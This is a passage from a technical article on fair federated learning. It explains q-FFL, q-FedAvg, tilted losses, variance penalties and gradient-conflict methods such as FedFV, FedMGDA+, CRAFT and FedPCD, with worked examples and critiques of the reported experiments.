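| $\infty$ (max-min fairness) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

With $\alpha = 0$, user 1 gets nothing, because serving that user takes up capacity on both links. As $\alpha$ grows, the rates approach max-min fairness, in which no user's rate can rise without lowering the rate of another user whose rate is equal or lower. Mo and Walrand proved this for any network of the kind they study.

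### From alpha-fairness to q-FFL

Li and colleagues adapted the idea by putting a device's loss where the transmission rate had been. Loss is something to reduce, so the sum has to be minimised, and the curve has to bend the other way if an extra unit of loss is to matter more on a device that already has a high one. Replacing $-\alpha$ with $q$ does this:

$$\min_w f_q(w), \qquad \text{where} \quad f_q(w) = \frac{1}{q+1}\sum_k p_k\, F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

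The losses must be nonnegative, and $p_k$ is the device's ordinary weight. By the chain rule, the factor $q+1$ cancels in the gradient:

$$\nabla f_q(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k\, F_k(w)^q\, \nabla F_k(w)$$

This is the ordinary gradient with an extra weight of $F_k^q$ on device $k$. If one device has a loss of 0.2 and another 1.0, the second gets 5 times the extra weight at $q = 1$, 25 times at $q = 2$ and 3,125 times at $q = 5$. The weights change during training because a device's loss depends on the current model, so a device that starts with a high loss gets less extra weight as the model improves for it.

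At $q = 0$ every extra weight is one, and the objective is the ordinary average loss. For very large $q$, it helps to multiply the objective by $q+1$ and take the $(q+1)$-th root, neither of which changes the best model. If device $j$ has the highest loss, then

$$p_j^{1/(q+1)} F_j \;\le\; \Big(\sum_k p_k F_k^{q+1}\Big)^{1/(q+1)} \;\le\; F_j.$$

As $q$ grows, the factor on the left approaches one, so the middle expression approaches the highest loss. The limit is therefore AFL's objective.

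The analogy with networks is incomplete, since no value of $q \ge 0$ corresponds to the logarithm at $\alpha = 1$. Bargaining arguments for proportional fairness could justify choosing $\alpha = 1$, but they don't justify any particular $q$. Developers have to choose $q$ by trying several values.

In the 90/10 example, setting the gradient to zero gives $\left(\frac{1-w}{w}\right)^{2q+1} = 9$, so

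$$w = \frac{1}{1 + 9^{1/(2q+1)}}.$$

| $q$ | $w$ | Loss on each of the ninety | Loss on each of the ten | Average loss | Standard deviation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.090 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.113 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.456 | 0.140 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.392 | 0.154 | 0.370 | 0.175 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.213 | 0.030 |
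| $\infty$ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

Moving from $q = 0$ to $q = 1$ cuts the ten devices' loss by 0.354 and adds 0.095 to the loss of each of the other ninety, so the average loss rises by about half. Setting $q = \infty$ makes the losses equal but nearly triples the average compared with $q = 0$.

In this example, $w$ also equals the ten devices' share of the total weight. Their share is 32.5% at $q = 1$, compared with 10% under ordinary training. If training with $q = 1$ starts from $w = 0.1$, their share is 90% in the first round because each of them has 81 times the loss of a majority device. The share falls as the losses become more even.

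### How q-FedAvg works

Li and colleagues minimise the new objective by leaving FedAvg's local training unchanged and adjusting how the server combines the results. Simply running FedAvg on $F_k^{q+1}$ instead of $F_k$ fails because local training works through the examples in small batches, which requires the loss to be an average over examples, and a power of an average isn't one. One round of their algorithm, q-FedAvg, goes as follows.

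1. The server picks devices at random, choosing device $k$ with probability $p_k$, and sends them the current model $w_t$.
2. Each device measures $F_k(w_t)$, its loss under the model it received.
3. It trains on its own data as in FedAvg, which gives a local model $\bar w_k$.
4. It computes $d_k = L\,(w_t - \bar w_k)$, where $1/L$ is a step size that the developer has tuned for ordinary training. If the local training were a single gradient step of size $1/L$, $d_k$ would be exactly the gradient $\nabla F_k$. After several steps it is only a substitute for the gradient.
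5. It sends back the weighted update $\Delta_k = F_k^q\, d_k$ and one extra number, $h_k = L F_k^q + q F_k^{q-1} \lVert d_k \rVert^2$.
6. The server adds up both quantities over the chosen devices and sets $w_{t+1} = w_t - \dfrac{\sum_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k h_k}$.

At $q = 0$, $\Delta_k = L(w_t - \bar w_k)$ and $h_k = L$, so the server's new model is the plain average of the local models, as in FedAvg.

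The number $h_k$ makes the step size adapt to $q$. Gradient descent is stable when its step is no larger than one divided by the curvature of the function, meaning how quickly its gradient can change. If $L$ bounds the curvature of $F_k$, differentiating $F_k^q \nabla F_k$ once more gives

$$\nabla^2\left(\frac{F_k^{q+1}}{q+1}\right) = F_k^q\, \nabla^2 F_k + q F_k^{q-1}\, \nabla F_k \nabla F_k^{\top},$$

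and the size of this is at most $L F_k^q + q F_k^{q-1} \lVert \nabla F_k \rVert^2$. That is $h_k$, with $d_k$ in place of the gradient. With a fixed step size, raising $q$ could make training very slow or unstable. At $q = 2$, for instance, a loss of 0.1 shrinks a device's gradient by a factor of 100, while a loss of 10 enlarges it by the same factor. In q-FedAvg the factor $F_k^q$ appears in both sums, so most of this change cancels. The developer can tune $L$ once, at $q = 0$, and reuse it for every other value.

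In the 90/10 example, $L = 2$. Suppose every device takes part and makes one gradient step. Starting from $w = 0.1$ with $q = 1$, each of the ninety devices sends $\Delta_k = 0.002$ and $h_k = 0.06$, and each of the other ten sends $-1.458$ and $4.86$. The sums are $-14.4$ and $54$, so the server moves $w$ to 0.367. The next two rounds bring it to 0.327 and then 0.325, which is the solution in the table above.

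q-FedAvg adds little communication, since each device sends one more number than in FedAvg. The server needs only the two sums, so it could combine the method with cryptography that hides individual updates. Li and colleagues describe taking several local steps as a heuristic. On most of their datasets, q-FedAvg converged in fewer rounds than a version that computes one gradient per round, but not on the synthetic dataset, where the devices' data differed most by design.

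### Why q = 1 narrows the spread of losses

Li and colleagues proved that the variance of the losses across devices is no greater for the best model at $q = 1$ than for the best model at $q = 0$. (They state that the variance is strictly smaller, but their proof allows it to be equal, as it is when every device has the same loss.) Suppose all devices have equal weight, and let $M(w)$ be the mean of the losses and $S(w)$ the mean of their squares. The variance is $S(w) - M(w)^2$. Let $w_0$ be the model that minimises $M$, the objective at $q = 0$, and let $w_1$ be the model that minimises $S$, the objective at $q = 1$.

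1. Since $w_1$ minimises $S$, $S(w_1) \le S(w_0)$.
2. Since $w_0$ minimises $M$ and losses are nonnegative, $M(w_1)^2 \ge M(w_0)^2$.
3. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $S(w_1) - M(w_1)^2 \le S(w_0) - M(w_0)^2$.

Step 2 also means that the average loss $M$ is at least as high at $q = 1$ as at $q = 0$. A higher average helps lower the variance, which equals $S - M^2$. In the 90/10 example, the variance falls from 0.0576 to 0.0111, with three quarters of the fall coming from a smaller $S$ and one quarter from a larger $M$. Jain's index of the losses equals $M^2/S$, so it can't get worse either.

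The proof covers only the step from $q = 0$ to $q = 1$. Li and colleagues also proved that, for two devices with convex losses, raising $q$ makes the losses steadily more even, as measured by entropy. They conjectured that the same holds for any number of devices.

These results concern training losses at exact optima. Training a neural network rarely finds an exact optimum, and more even losses don't necessarily mean more even accuracy. An example that Mohri and colleagues use for another purpose illustrates the difference between even losses and even accuracy. Two devices always have the same input. The right answer is always "yes" on the first device, and "yes" half the time, at random, on the second. A model must therefore give both devices the same probability of "yes".

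| Objective | Probability of "yes" | Loss on device 1 | Loss on device 2 | Accuracy on device 1 | Accuracy on device 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($q = 0$) | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 100% | 50% |
| $q = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 100% | 50% |
| Minimax ($q \to \infty$) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Depends on how ties are broken | 50% |

For every finite $q$, the probability stays above one half, so the model answers "yes" and the accuracies remain 50 points apart, however close the losses get. At the minimax solution, the model gives both answers equal probability, but this does not improve the second device's accuracy.

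### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested q-FFL on four datasets, using linear models for the first two and recurrent neural networks for the two text datasets. They trained with ten devices per round. They chose $q$ from nine values ranging from 0.001 to 15, using the validation data and their 1% limit on changes to the average. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary training and the second is for q-FFL. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five random splits.

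| Dataset | Chosen $q$ | Average accuracy | Worst-10% accuracy | Variance of accuracy | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8% / 79.0% | 18.8% / 31.1% | 724 ± 72 / 472 ± 14 | 35% |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% / 87.7% | 43.0% / 69.9% | 291 ± 18 / 48 ± 5 | 84% |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1% / 66.5% | 15.9% / 23.0% | 697 ± 132 / 509 ± 30 | 27% |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1% / 52.1% | 39.7% / 42.1% | 82 ± 41 / 54 ± 27 | 34% |

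The paper's headline result is that q-FFL reduces the variance by 45% on average at the same overall accuracy. That figure is the mean of the last column, and without the vehicle data it would be 32%. Average accuracy stayed about the same or rose on three datasets, but it fell by 1.8 points on the synthetic data.

The vehicle result is large and far outside the variation between splits, but it depends on very few devices. The network has 23 sensors, so the worst tenth is two or three sensors. Two sensors at 43% accuracy would alone account for more than half of the original variance.

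The Shakespeare result is much less certain. The two ranges, 41 to 123 and 27 to 81, overlap widely. Reweighting is also a doubtful explanation, because $q = 0.001$ hardly changes the weights. Even a role with 100 times the loss of another would get only 0.5% more weight, which can't plausibly explain why average accuracy on the training lines fell from 72.7% to 66.7%. The fall may instead come from the second term in $h_k$, which grows with the square of how far a device moves the model in local training. For a device with a lot of text, this term might be large enough to shorten the server's steps even at a tiny $q$, with an effect similar to stopping training early. That would also fit the small rise in test accuracy.

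The effect was stronger on the training data, as expected from the proof. The variance there fell by 51% on the synthetic data, 84% on the vehicle data, 49% on the tweets and 52% on Shakespeare.

Li and colleagues also tested synthetic data generated at two levels of heterogeneity. With 100 devices, $q = 1$ lowered the variance from 452 to 362 at the milder level and from 618 to 484 at the stronger one. With 50 devices, the variance fell less, from 370 to 317 at the milder level and from 421 to 396 at the stronger one, and the fall at the stronger level is well within the variation between runs.

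Another option is to train several models with different values of $q$ and let each device keep the one that does best on its own validation data. On the vehicle sensors, this raised average accuracy to 88.5% and kept the variance at 52. Accuracy on the best tenth of sensors, which had fallen from 95.7% to 94.0% under q-FFL with $q = 5$, recovered to 95.8%. On Shakespeare, the variance was 72, so most of the apparent gain disappeared. Training several models multiplies the computation, and the devices no longer share a single model.

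### Is the exponent doing the work?

A simpler way to help devices with little data is to give every device the same weight. Li and colleagues tested this by choosing devices with equal probability in each round.

| Dataset | Variance: ordinary / equal weights / q-FFL | Average accuracy: ordinary / equal weights / q-FFL |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 724 / 525 / 472 | 80.8% / 82.2% / 79.0% |
| Vehicle sensors | 291 / 267 / 48 | 87.3% / 86.8% / 87.7% |
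| Tweets | 697 / 560 / 509 | 65.1% / 66.6% / 66.5% |
| Shakespeare | 82 / 71 / 54 | 51.1% / 50.9% / 52.1% |

q-FFL had the lowest variance on all four datasets. On the synthetic data and the tweets, however, equal weights achieved about three quarters of the same reduction. On the synthetic data they also gave an average 3.2 points higher than q-FFL, and the worst tenth of devices did almost as well (30.0% against 31.1%). A developer might reasonably prefer equal weights there.

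The vehicle data is again the exception. The sensors hold similar amounts of data, so ordinary training already weights them almost equally. The sensors with low accuracy evidently had unusual data rather than little data, and only a method that responds to the loss could identify them.

Li and colleagues compared q-FFL with AFL on the census and clothing data from the AFL paper, treating each domain as a device. They chose AFL's step sizes to give the highest test accuracy on the worst-performing device, which should favour AFL.

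| Method | Census: average | Census: doctorates | Clothing: average | Clothing: shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.2% | 69.9% | 78.8% | 66.0% |
| AFL | 82.5% | 73.0 ± 2.2% | 77.8% | 71.4 ± 4.2% |
| q-FFL, smaller $q$ | 82.6% | 74.1 ± 0.6% | 77.8% | 74.2 ± 0.3% |
| q-FFL, larger $q$ | 82.3% | 74.4 ± 0.9% | 77.1% | 74.7 ± 0.9% |

q-FFL beats AFL on the worst device, even though AFL optimises for that device directly. At its exact optimum, AFL would make the highest training loss on any device as low as possible, so it must have stopped short of that optimum or done worse on new data. Li and colleagues found that AFL converged more slowly, and they suspect this is because the highest loss is not a smooth function of the model, since it has a kink wherever a different device becomes the worst. The comparison is thus better evidence for q-FFL's training algorithm than for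 its objective.

The census result also raises doubt about how much the exponent $q$ contributes. At the smaller $q$ tested, 0.01, a device with twice the loss gets only 0.7% more weight, yet accuracy on people with doctorates rose by 4.2 points. A likely explanation is that both devices took part in every round. In q-FedAvg, the amount of data affects only a device's chance of selection, so if the server selects every device, the 413 people with doctorates count as much as the other 32,148. Most of the gain may therefore come from equal weighting. Equal weighting can't explain the clothing result, where the classes are of equal size and the values of $q$ were 5 and 15.

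### Tilted losses and penalties on spread

The researchers behind q-FFL later proposed a close relative, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, present as a general tool for machine learning. Applied to devices of equal weight, the tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{\,t F_k(w)}\right).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the average loss, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the highest loss. Device $k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{tF_k}$, so the weights depend on differences between losses, whereas in q-FFL they depend on ratios. If two devices have losses of 0.01 and 0.02, q-FFL with $q = 1$ gives the second twice the weight of the first, while the tilted loss with $t = 1$ gives it 1% more. The tilted loss is therefore less sensitive to small differences between devices whose losses are already low.

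The theory is also more complete than q-FFL's. For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, the 2020 paper proves that raising a positive $t$ never increases the variance of the losses and never lowers their average. The result holds for every positive $t$, while the variance proof for q-FFL compares only two values of $q$.

Both methods can give too much weight to a device whose labels are wrong, because its loss will also be high. A negative tilt gives high losses less weight. The 2020 paper combines the two tilts, applying a negative one to individual examples and a positive one to groups. In one test on data about the virus HIV-1, the researchers made one class rare and scrambled 30% of the labels. Accuracy on the rare class was 24.0% with ordinary training and 77.8% with the combined tilt. The groups in that test were classes, so the result isn't direct evidence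 about devices.

Another approach is to add the variance of the losses to the objective as a penalty:

$$\bar F(w) + \frac{\beta}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(F_k(w) - \bar F(w)\big)^2$$

Here $\bar F$ is the average loss and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) studies this objective and relates it to q-FFL. With equal weights, the q-FFL objective at $q = 1$ is half the mean of the squared losses, which equals $\frac{1}{2}\bar F^2$ plus half the variance. It therefore also penalizes variance, but uses the square of the average loss instead of the average itself.

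AFL has a similar connection to the variance of the losses. Mohri and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty, $\mu \sum_k (\lambda_k - p_k)^2/p_k$, from the weighted loss to discourage weights $\lambda_k$ that are far from the data shares $p_k$. If $\mu$ is large enough that no weight reaches zero, the maximizing weights are $\lambda_k = p_k\big(1 + (F_k - \bar F)/2\mu\big)$, and the learner minimizes the average loss plus the variance divided by $4\mu$, with both computed using the weights $p_k$. Changing $\mu$ adjusts this version of AFL, so the criticism by Li and colleagues that AFL is rigid applies only to the version without the penalty.

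In the 90/10 example, all these methods can reach the same model. A tilt of $t \approx 4.2$ or a penalty of $\beta \approx 7.1$ gives $w = 0.325$, just as $q = 1$ does. In other cases, the methods can differ sharply. Differentiating the variance penalty shows that device $k$ gets a weight proportional to $1 + \beta(F_k - \bar F)$, which is negative if the device's loss is far enough below the average. Training then pushes the model to do worse on that device.

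Suppose one device has a loss of 1 for every value of $w$, and another has a loss of $w^2$. With $\beta = 4$, the variance penalty leads to $w^2 = 0.5$, which harms the second device without helping the first, an outcome philosophers call levelling down. q-FFL and the tilted loss are both minimized at $w = 0$, because their objectives rise whenever one device's loss rises and no other falls. Plain AFL's objective is the same for all values of $w$ between −1 and 1, since the highest loss is always 1 in that range.

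Kharaghani and colleagues also propose penalising differences between the devices' gradients instead of their losses. They report that this made accuracy more even on several benchmarks, with a similar or higher average. In the 90/10 example, the penalty would leave $w$ at 0.1, because the two groups' gradients, $2w$ and $2w - 2$, always differ by 2, which makes the penalty constant.

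## Can accuracy be evened out without lowering the average?

Accuracy can sometimes be evened out without lowering the average. Once training has found the model with the lowest average loss, any change that helps one device must hurt another. But federated training often stops well short of that model, and a change can then both help the worst-served devices and raise the average. Several methods are designed to find such changes by altering how the server combines the devices' updates, whereas q-FFL and AFL alter the objective. In a 2026 comparison, one of these methods raised average accuracy from 48% to 72%, and accuracy on the worst tenth of devices from 19% to 53%. However, the comparison used images that were artificially divided among devices, and most of the gain seems to come from reusing the updates of absent devices.

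### When a trade-off is forced

Let $w^*$ be the model with the lowest average loss. The gradient of the average is zero there:

$$\sum_k p_k \nabla F_k(w^*) = 0$$

As before, a small step $\eta d$ changes the loss on device $k$ by about $-\eta\langle \nabla F_k, d\rangle$. The weighted sum of these changes is zero for every direction $d$, so if the loss falls on one device, it must rise on another. Larger changes can't avoid this either, because a model with a lower loss on one device and no higher loss on any other would have a lower average than $w^*$, which is impossible. In economic terms, $w^*$ is Pareto optimal. *AdaFed* (2024) notes that different weights $p_k$ lead to different Pareto optimal solutions.

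The trade-off concerns training losses, so test accuracy can sometimes become more even without a lower average. On the vehicle sensors, for example, q-FFL made accuracy much more even while the average rose slightly.

A model can also be Pareto-stationary without minimising the average loss. This means that the devices' gradients cancel under some set of nonnegative weights that add up to one. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) points out that no direction lowers every device's loss at such a point. In the 90/10 example, the two groups' gradients have opposite signs whenever $w$ is between 0 and 1, so every model in that range is Pareto-stationary, although only $w = 0.1$ minimises the average.

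With a single parameter, as in that example, there is often no direction that lowers every device's loss. A real network has far more parameters than there are devices in a round. Wang, Liu and Thuerey, who developed CRAFT, argue that the devices' updates are then almost always linearly independent, meaning that no update is a linear combination of the others. If the updates are independent, some direction lowers the loss of every participating device, at least for a small enough step. At $w^*$ the gradients of all the devices are dependent, because their weighted sum is zero, so such a direction is no longer guaranteed.

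### How averaging can harm a device

Suppose a model has two parameters, and two devices send the gradients $g_A = (4, 1)$ and $g_B = (-1, 1)$. Their average is $(1.5, 1)$. After a step of size $\eta$ along the average, the loss on device A falls by about $(4 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 1)\,\eta = 7\eta$, and the loss on device B rises by about $-(-1 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 1)\,\eta = 0.5\eta$. A step along $(0, 1)$ would have lowered both losses.

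The inner product of the two gradients is $-3$, so they conflict. Device A's gradient is also almost three times as long, so it dominates the average. If two gradients are equally long, their average can't conflict with either. *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) identifies conflicting gradients of unequal length as a cause of unfairness.

The table compares several remedies on these two gradients. Every step has the same length as the plain average, and the last three columns give the fall in loss per unit of step size.

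| How the server combines the updates | Step | Fall in A's loss | Fall in B's loss | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (FedAvg) | (1.50, 1.00) | 7.00 | −0.50 | 3.25 |
| Smallest correction to the average (FedPCD, $\tau = 0.1$) | (1.14, 1.40) | 5.95 | 0.26 | 3.11 |
| Conflicting components removed (FedFV) | (0.93, 1.55) | 5.26 | 0.62 | 2.94 |
| Shortest combination of equal-length updates (FedMGDA+) | (0.48, 1.74) | 3.66 | 1.26 | 2.46 |
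| Shortest combination of the original updates (MGDA) | (0.00, 1.80) | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

All four alternatives help both devices, but each lowers the average loss by less than plain averaging does. Any alternative will do so when the step is small and every device takes part, because the averaged gradient is the direction in which the average loss falls fastest. A method can therefore reach a better average than FedAvg only through what happens over many rounds, or because the devices in a round don't represent the rest.

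### Removing the conflicting components

FedFV, the method that Wang, Fan and colleagues propose, edits the updates before averaging them. If $g_A$ conflicts with $g_B$, the server removes the part of $g_A$ that points against $g_B$:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{\langle g_A, g_B\rangle}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\, g_B$$

In the example, this adds $1.5\,g_B$ to $g_A$ and gives $(2.5, 2.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_B$. The server does the same for device B, averages the two edited updates, and rescales the result to the length of the original average.

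With more than two devices, removing one conflict can bring back another, so the order matters. FedFV goes through the devices from lowest to highest loss, so it removes conflicts with the worst-served devices last. It also leaves the updates from a chosen share of the highest-loss devices unedited.

A test with three devices, each holding one type of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST images, shows how much that last choice matters. (The paper labels the spread as variance, but the figures are standard deviations.)

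| Method | Shirts | Pullovers | T-shirts | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.3% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% | 11.5 points |
| FedFV, all updates edited | 61.1% | 89.3% | 91.1% | 80.5% | 13.8 points |
| FedFV, two highest-loss devices unedited | 77.9% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 80.3% | 1.8 points |
| AFL | 76.6% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 78.1% | 1.1 points |

Removing every conflict made accuracy less even than under FedAvg. The spread narrowed only when the server also favoured the devices with high losses. That version barely changed the average and did better than AFL on all three devices. But while accuracy improved on shirts, it fell by 5.6 points on pullovers and 8.5 on T-shirts, so some devices can lose accuracy even when the average stays the same.

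### Finding a direction that helps every device

Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *FedMGDA+*, treat each device's loss as a separate objective. Their method builds on the multiple gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, which looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

$$d = \sum_k \lambda_k g_k, \quad \text{with } \lambda \text{ chosen to minimise } \Big\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k g_k \Big\rVert^2$$

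The weights $\lambda_k$ are nonnegative and add up to one. In the example they are 0.2 for device A and 0.8 for device B, which gives $d = (0, 1)$.

The direction $d$ is the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Every point on the segment from $d$ to $g_k$ is also a weighted average of the gradients, so none is shorter than $d$. Moving from $d$ toward $g_k$ therefore doesn't reduce the length at first, so $\langle d, g_k - d\rangle \ge 0$, which gives $\langle d, g_k\rangle \ge \lVert d\rVert^2$. If $d$ isn't zero, a small descent step along it lowers the loss of every device in the round. If $d$ is zero, the model is Pareto-stationary and training stops.

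MGDA may stop at a poor model. If training in the 90/10 example starts at $w = 0.8$ and every device takes part, MGDA stays there. The average loss is then 0.58, compared with 0.09 at the best model, and the majority is worse off. *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, names the lack of control over which solution is reached as the main disadvantage of such methods.

FedMGDA+ first scales all updates to the same length. A parameter, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the weights can move from preset values. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the weights are fixed, as in FedAvg, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ they are free. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights may give a higher average. Their method has an advantage over AFL and q-FFL when participants might cheat. Under those methods, a device can gain influence by reporting an inflated loss. This doesn't work under FedMGDA+,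 because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient, and multiplying the loss changes only the gradient's length, which the scaling removes.

The guarantee covers only the devices in the current round. The shortest vector can also become very short when the devices' updates conflict, which slows training. FedLF, from 2024, tries to improve on this by treating each layer of the network separately and adding a direction that explicitly promotes fairness. It also uses stored updates from devices that took part in recent rounds.

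### Changing the usual step as little as possible

Two methods from 2026 start from a step that the server would be happy to take and correct it only where necessary. In CRAFT, the starting point is the direction of the previous round's step, $\hat g$. The server finds the nearest step $g$ that satisfies

$$\langle u_k, g\rangle = \rho_k \quad \text{for every device } k \text{ in the round,}$$

where $u_k$ is the device's update scaled to length one and $\rho_k$ is its share of the round's data. Because every $\rho_k$ is positive, the step conflicts with no participating device. CRAFT solves this problem separately for each layer.

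FedPCD, by Irshaid and colleagues, starts instead from the current FedAvg average. Let $\tilde g_0$ be that average and $\tilde g_k$ the update from device $k$, all scaled to length one. The server solves

$$\min_d\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d - \tilde g_0\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \tilde g_k, d\rangle \ge \tau \lVert \tilde g_k\rVert^2 \ \text{ for every device } k \text{ in the round.}$$

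The parameter $\tau$ sets the minimum progress for each device. If the average meets every device's minimum, the server uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the server adds just enough of the neglected devices' updates to meet the minimums. In the two-device example with $\tau = 0.1$, the inner product of $\tilde g_0$ and $\tilde g_B$ is −0.196, which is 0.296 below $\tau$, so the server adds $0.296\,\tilde g_B$. It then scales the result back to the length of the original average, which avoids the very short steps of MGDA.

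Minimums are easier to satisfy than CRAFT's exact targets. Suppose three unit-length updates point right, up and diagonally between the two, and the target for the step's inner product with each is $\tau$. Only the step $(\tau, \tau)$ meets the first two targets exactly, but its inner product with the diagonal update is $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$. No step therefore meets all three targets exactly, but $(\tau, \tau)$ meets all three as minimums.

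### What the FedPCD guarantee assumes

Irshaid and colleagues prove that, as FedPCD training continues, the gradient of the average loss shrinks toward zero and so does the gradient of each device's own loss. The average squared length of the first gradient over $T$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $T$. The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- Every device takes part in every round, uses all its data at each step and takes the same number of local steps.
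- The server uses no stored updates from earlier rounds.
- The losses are smooth, and the step sizes are small enough.
- The optimisation problem has a solution in every round, and the cosine of the angle between the step and each device's update never falls below some fixed positive number.

The last assumption rules out a lasting trade-off. At the lowest average loss, the weighted gradients sum to zero, so no direction can have a positive inner product with all of them unless each is zero. The theorem therefore applies only if training can approach a model that is stationary for every device at once. No such model exists in the 90/10 example, where the ninety devices need $w = 0$ and the other ten need $w = 1$.

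Even under these assumptions, the protection covers only the direction of each step. Irshaid and colleagues state that a step may still be long enough to raise some device's loss, and that the theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy. The theorem also does not cover their main experiments, because only 5% or 10% of the devices took part in each round and the server used stored updates.

### The FedPCD comparison

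Irshaid and colleagues compared FedPCD with ten other methods on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. They divided each dataset among 100 simulated devices at three levels of heterogeneity, with 5% or 10% of the devices taking part in each round, for a total of 18 settings. They averaged the results over five random seeds. For each seed, every method used the same division of the data, initial model and sequence of participants.

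The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 5% participation and the strongest heterogeneity, where a typical device has images of little more than one of the ten classes.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Worst-10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.09% | 19.55 points | 18.74% |
| q-FFL | 50.62% | 17.16 points | 24.00% |
| FedLF | 65.59% | 13.00 points | 38.58% |
| FedPCD | 71.90% | about 10.3 points | 52.88% |

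FedPCD had the highest average accuracy in all 18 settings and the highest worst-10% accuracy in 17. But it had more chances to score highest, because the researchers report its results for six values of $\tau$ in each setting. They tried at most three values of any baseline's main parameter and kept one per dataset. With $\tau$ fixed at 0.02, FedPCD's lead over CRAFT in average accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 0.03 points at the mildest heterogeneity and 5% participation.

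This was the best setting for q-FFL. In the other five CIFAR-10 settings, its worst-10% accuracy was within 1.3 points of FedAvg's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. On CIFAR-100, its average and worst-10% accuracy were both lower than FedAvg's in all six settings. One likely reason is that q-FFL can only change the weights of the five or ten devices in the current round.

FedLF was fairer than FedPCD on Fashion-MNIST at the strongest heterogeneity and 10% participation. Its worst-10% accuracy was 65.73%, against 63.22% for FedPCD, and its spread was smaller, while FedPCD's average was only 0.9 points higher. On CIFAR-10 at the same heterogeneity and participation, the two methods performed almost equally. FedLF was much less reliable on CIFAR-100, where its average fell below FedAvg's in three of the six settings.

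FedPCD didn't narrow the spread in every setting. On CIFAR-100 at the strongest heterogeneity and 5% participation, it raised average accuracy from FedAvg's 9.08% to 18.33%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 9.6 to about 12 points. FedAvg's low average had probably left little room for devices to differ. Jain's index still improved, from 0.48 to 0.70.

### Why the average could rise so much

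These results are consistent with the argument that a trade-off is forced at the optimum, because FedAvg was far from its optimum. If devices count in proportion to their data, the average training loss is an average over all the images, so it is the same function of the parameters however the images are divided among the devices. Yet with the same network and participation rate, FedAvg reached 71.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the mildest heterogeneity and only 48.09% at the strongest. The parameters that gave 72% in the first case would have done about as well on the same images in the second, but training didn't reach them.

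Each round trains on five devices with roughly one class each, which pulls the model toward at most about five of the ten classes. Irshaid and colleagues scored the model from the final round, so FedAvg's results probably depend heavily on which devices happened to take part near the end.

FedPCD counters this with stored updates. For ten rounds after a device takes part, the server keeps its latest update and requires each new step to make progress for that device too. On average, the requirements then cover about 43 of the 100 devices at 5% participation and 69 at 10%, instead of five and ten. The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-10, at the strongest heterogeneity and 10% participation:

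| Version | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Worst-10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 57.47% | 15.93 points | 29.93% |
| FedPCD without stored updates | 59.26% | 16.24 points | 29.65% |
| FedPCD with $\tau = 0$ | 74.31% | 9.15 points | 57.55% |
| FedPCD without the average as its starting point | 70.75% | 12.14 points | 46.86% |
| Full FedPCD | 74.84% | 8.89 points | 58.03% |

Without stored updates, FedPCD's accuracy was no more even across devices than FedAvg's and only slightly higher. Requiring positive progress for each device, instead of only avoiding conflict ($\tau = 0$), added only about half a point. Evidently, resolving conflicts among the current participants achieved little here, and nearly all the gain came from including absent devices.

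The baselines fit this explanation. In the main table's setting, the five most accurate methods were FedPCD, FedLF, CRAFT, FedFV and q-FFL, and the first four use information from earlier rounds. FedMGDA+, which resolves conflicts without such information, reached 39.39%, well below FedAvg.

Wang, Liu and Thuerey tested FedFV and FedLF without their stored updates. They used handwritten characters divided among 1,000 devices, ten of which took part in each round.

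| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Worst-10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 57.0% | 13.6 points | 30.5% |
| q-FFL | 55.5% | 13.7 points | 29.8% |
| FedFV, no stored updates | 48.9% | 14.4 points | 24.6% |
| FedLF, no stored updates | 42.6% | 15.4 points | 17.7% |
| FedMGDA+ | 38.6% | 16.6 points | 13.3% |
| FedAvg with server momentum | 65.5% | 12.5 points | 40.8% |
| CRAFT | 70.6% | 11.5 points | 47.4% |

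With server momentum, the server mixes each round's average with those of earlier rounds. This raised average accuracy by 8.5 points and worst-10% accuracy by 10.3, and narrowed the spread, although the technique isn't designed for fairness. Irshaid and colleagues didn't include it among their ten baselines, so their comparison can't show how much FedPCD improves on this much simpler method. CRAFT beat momentum on all three measures.

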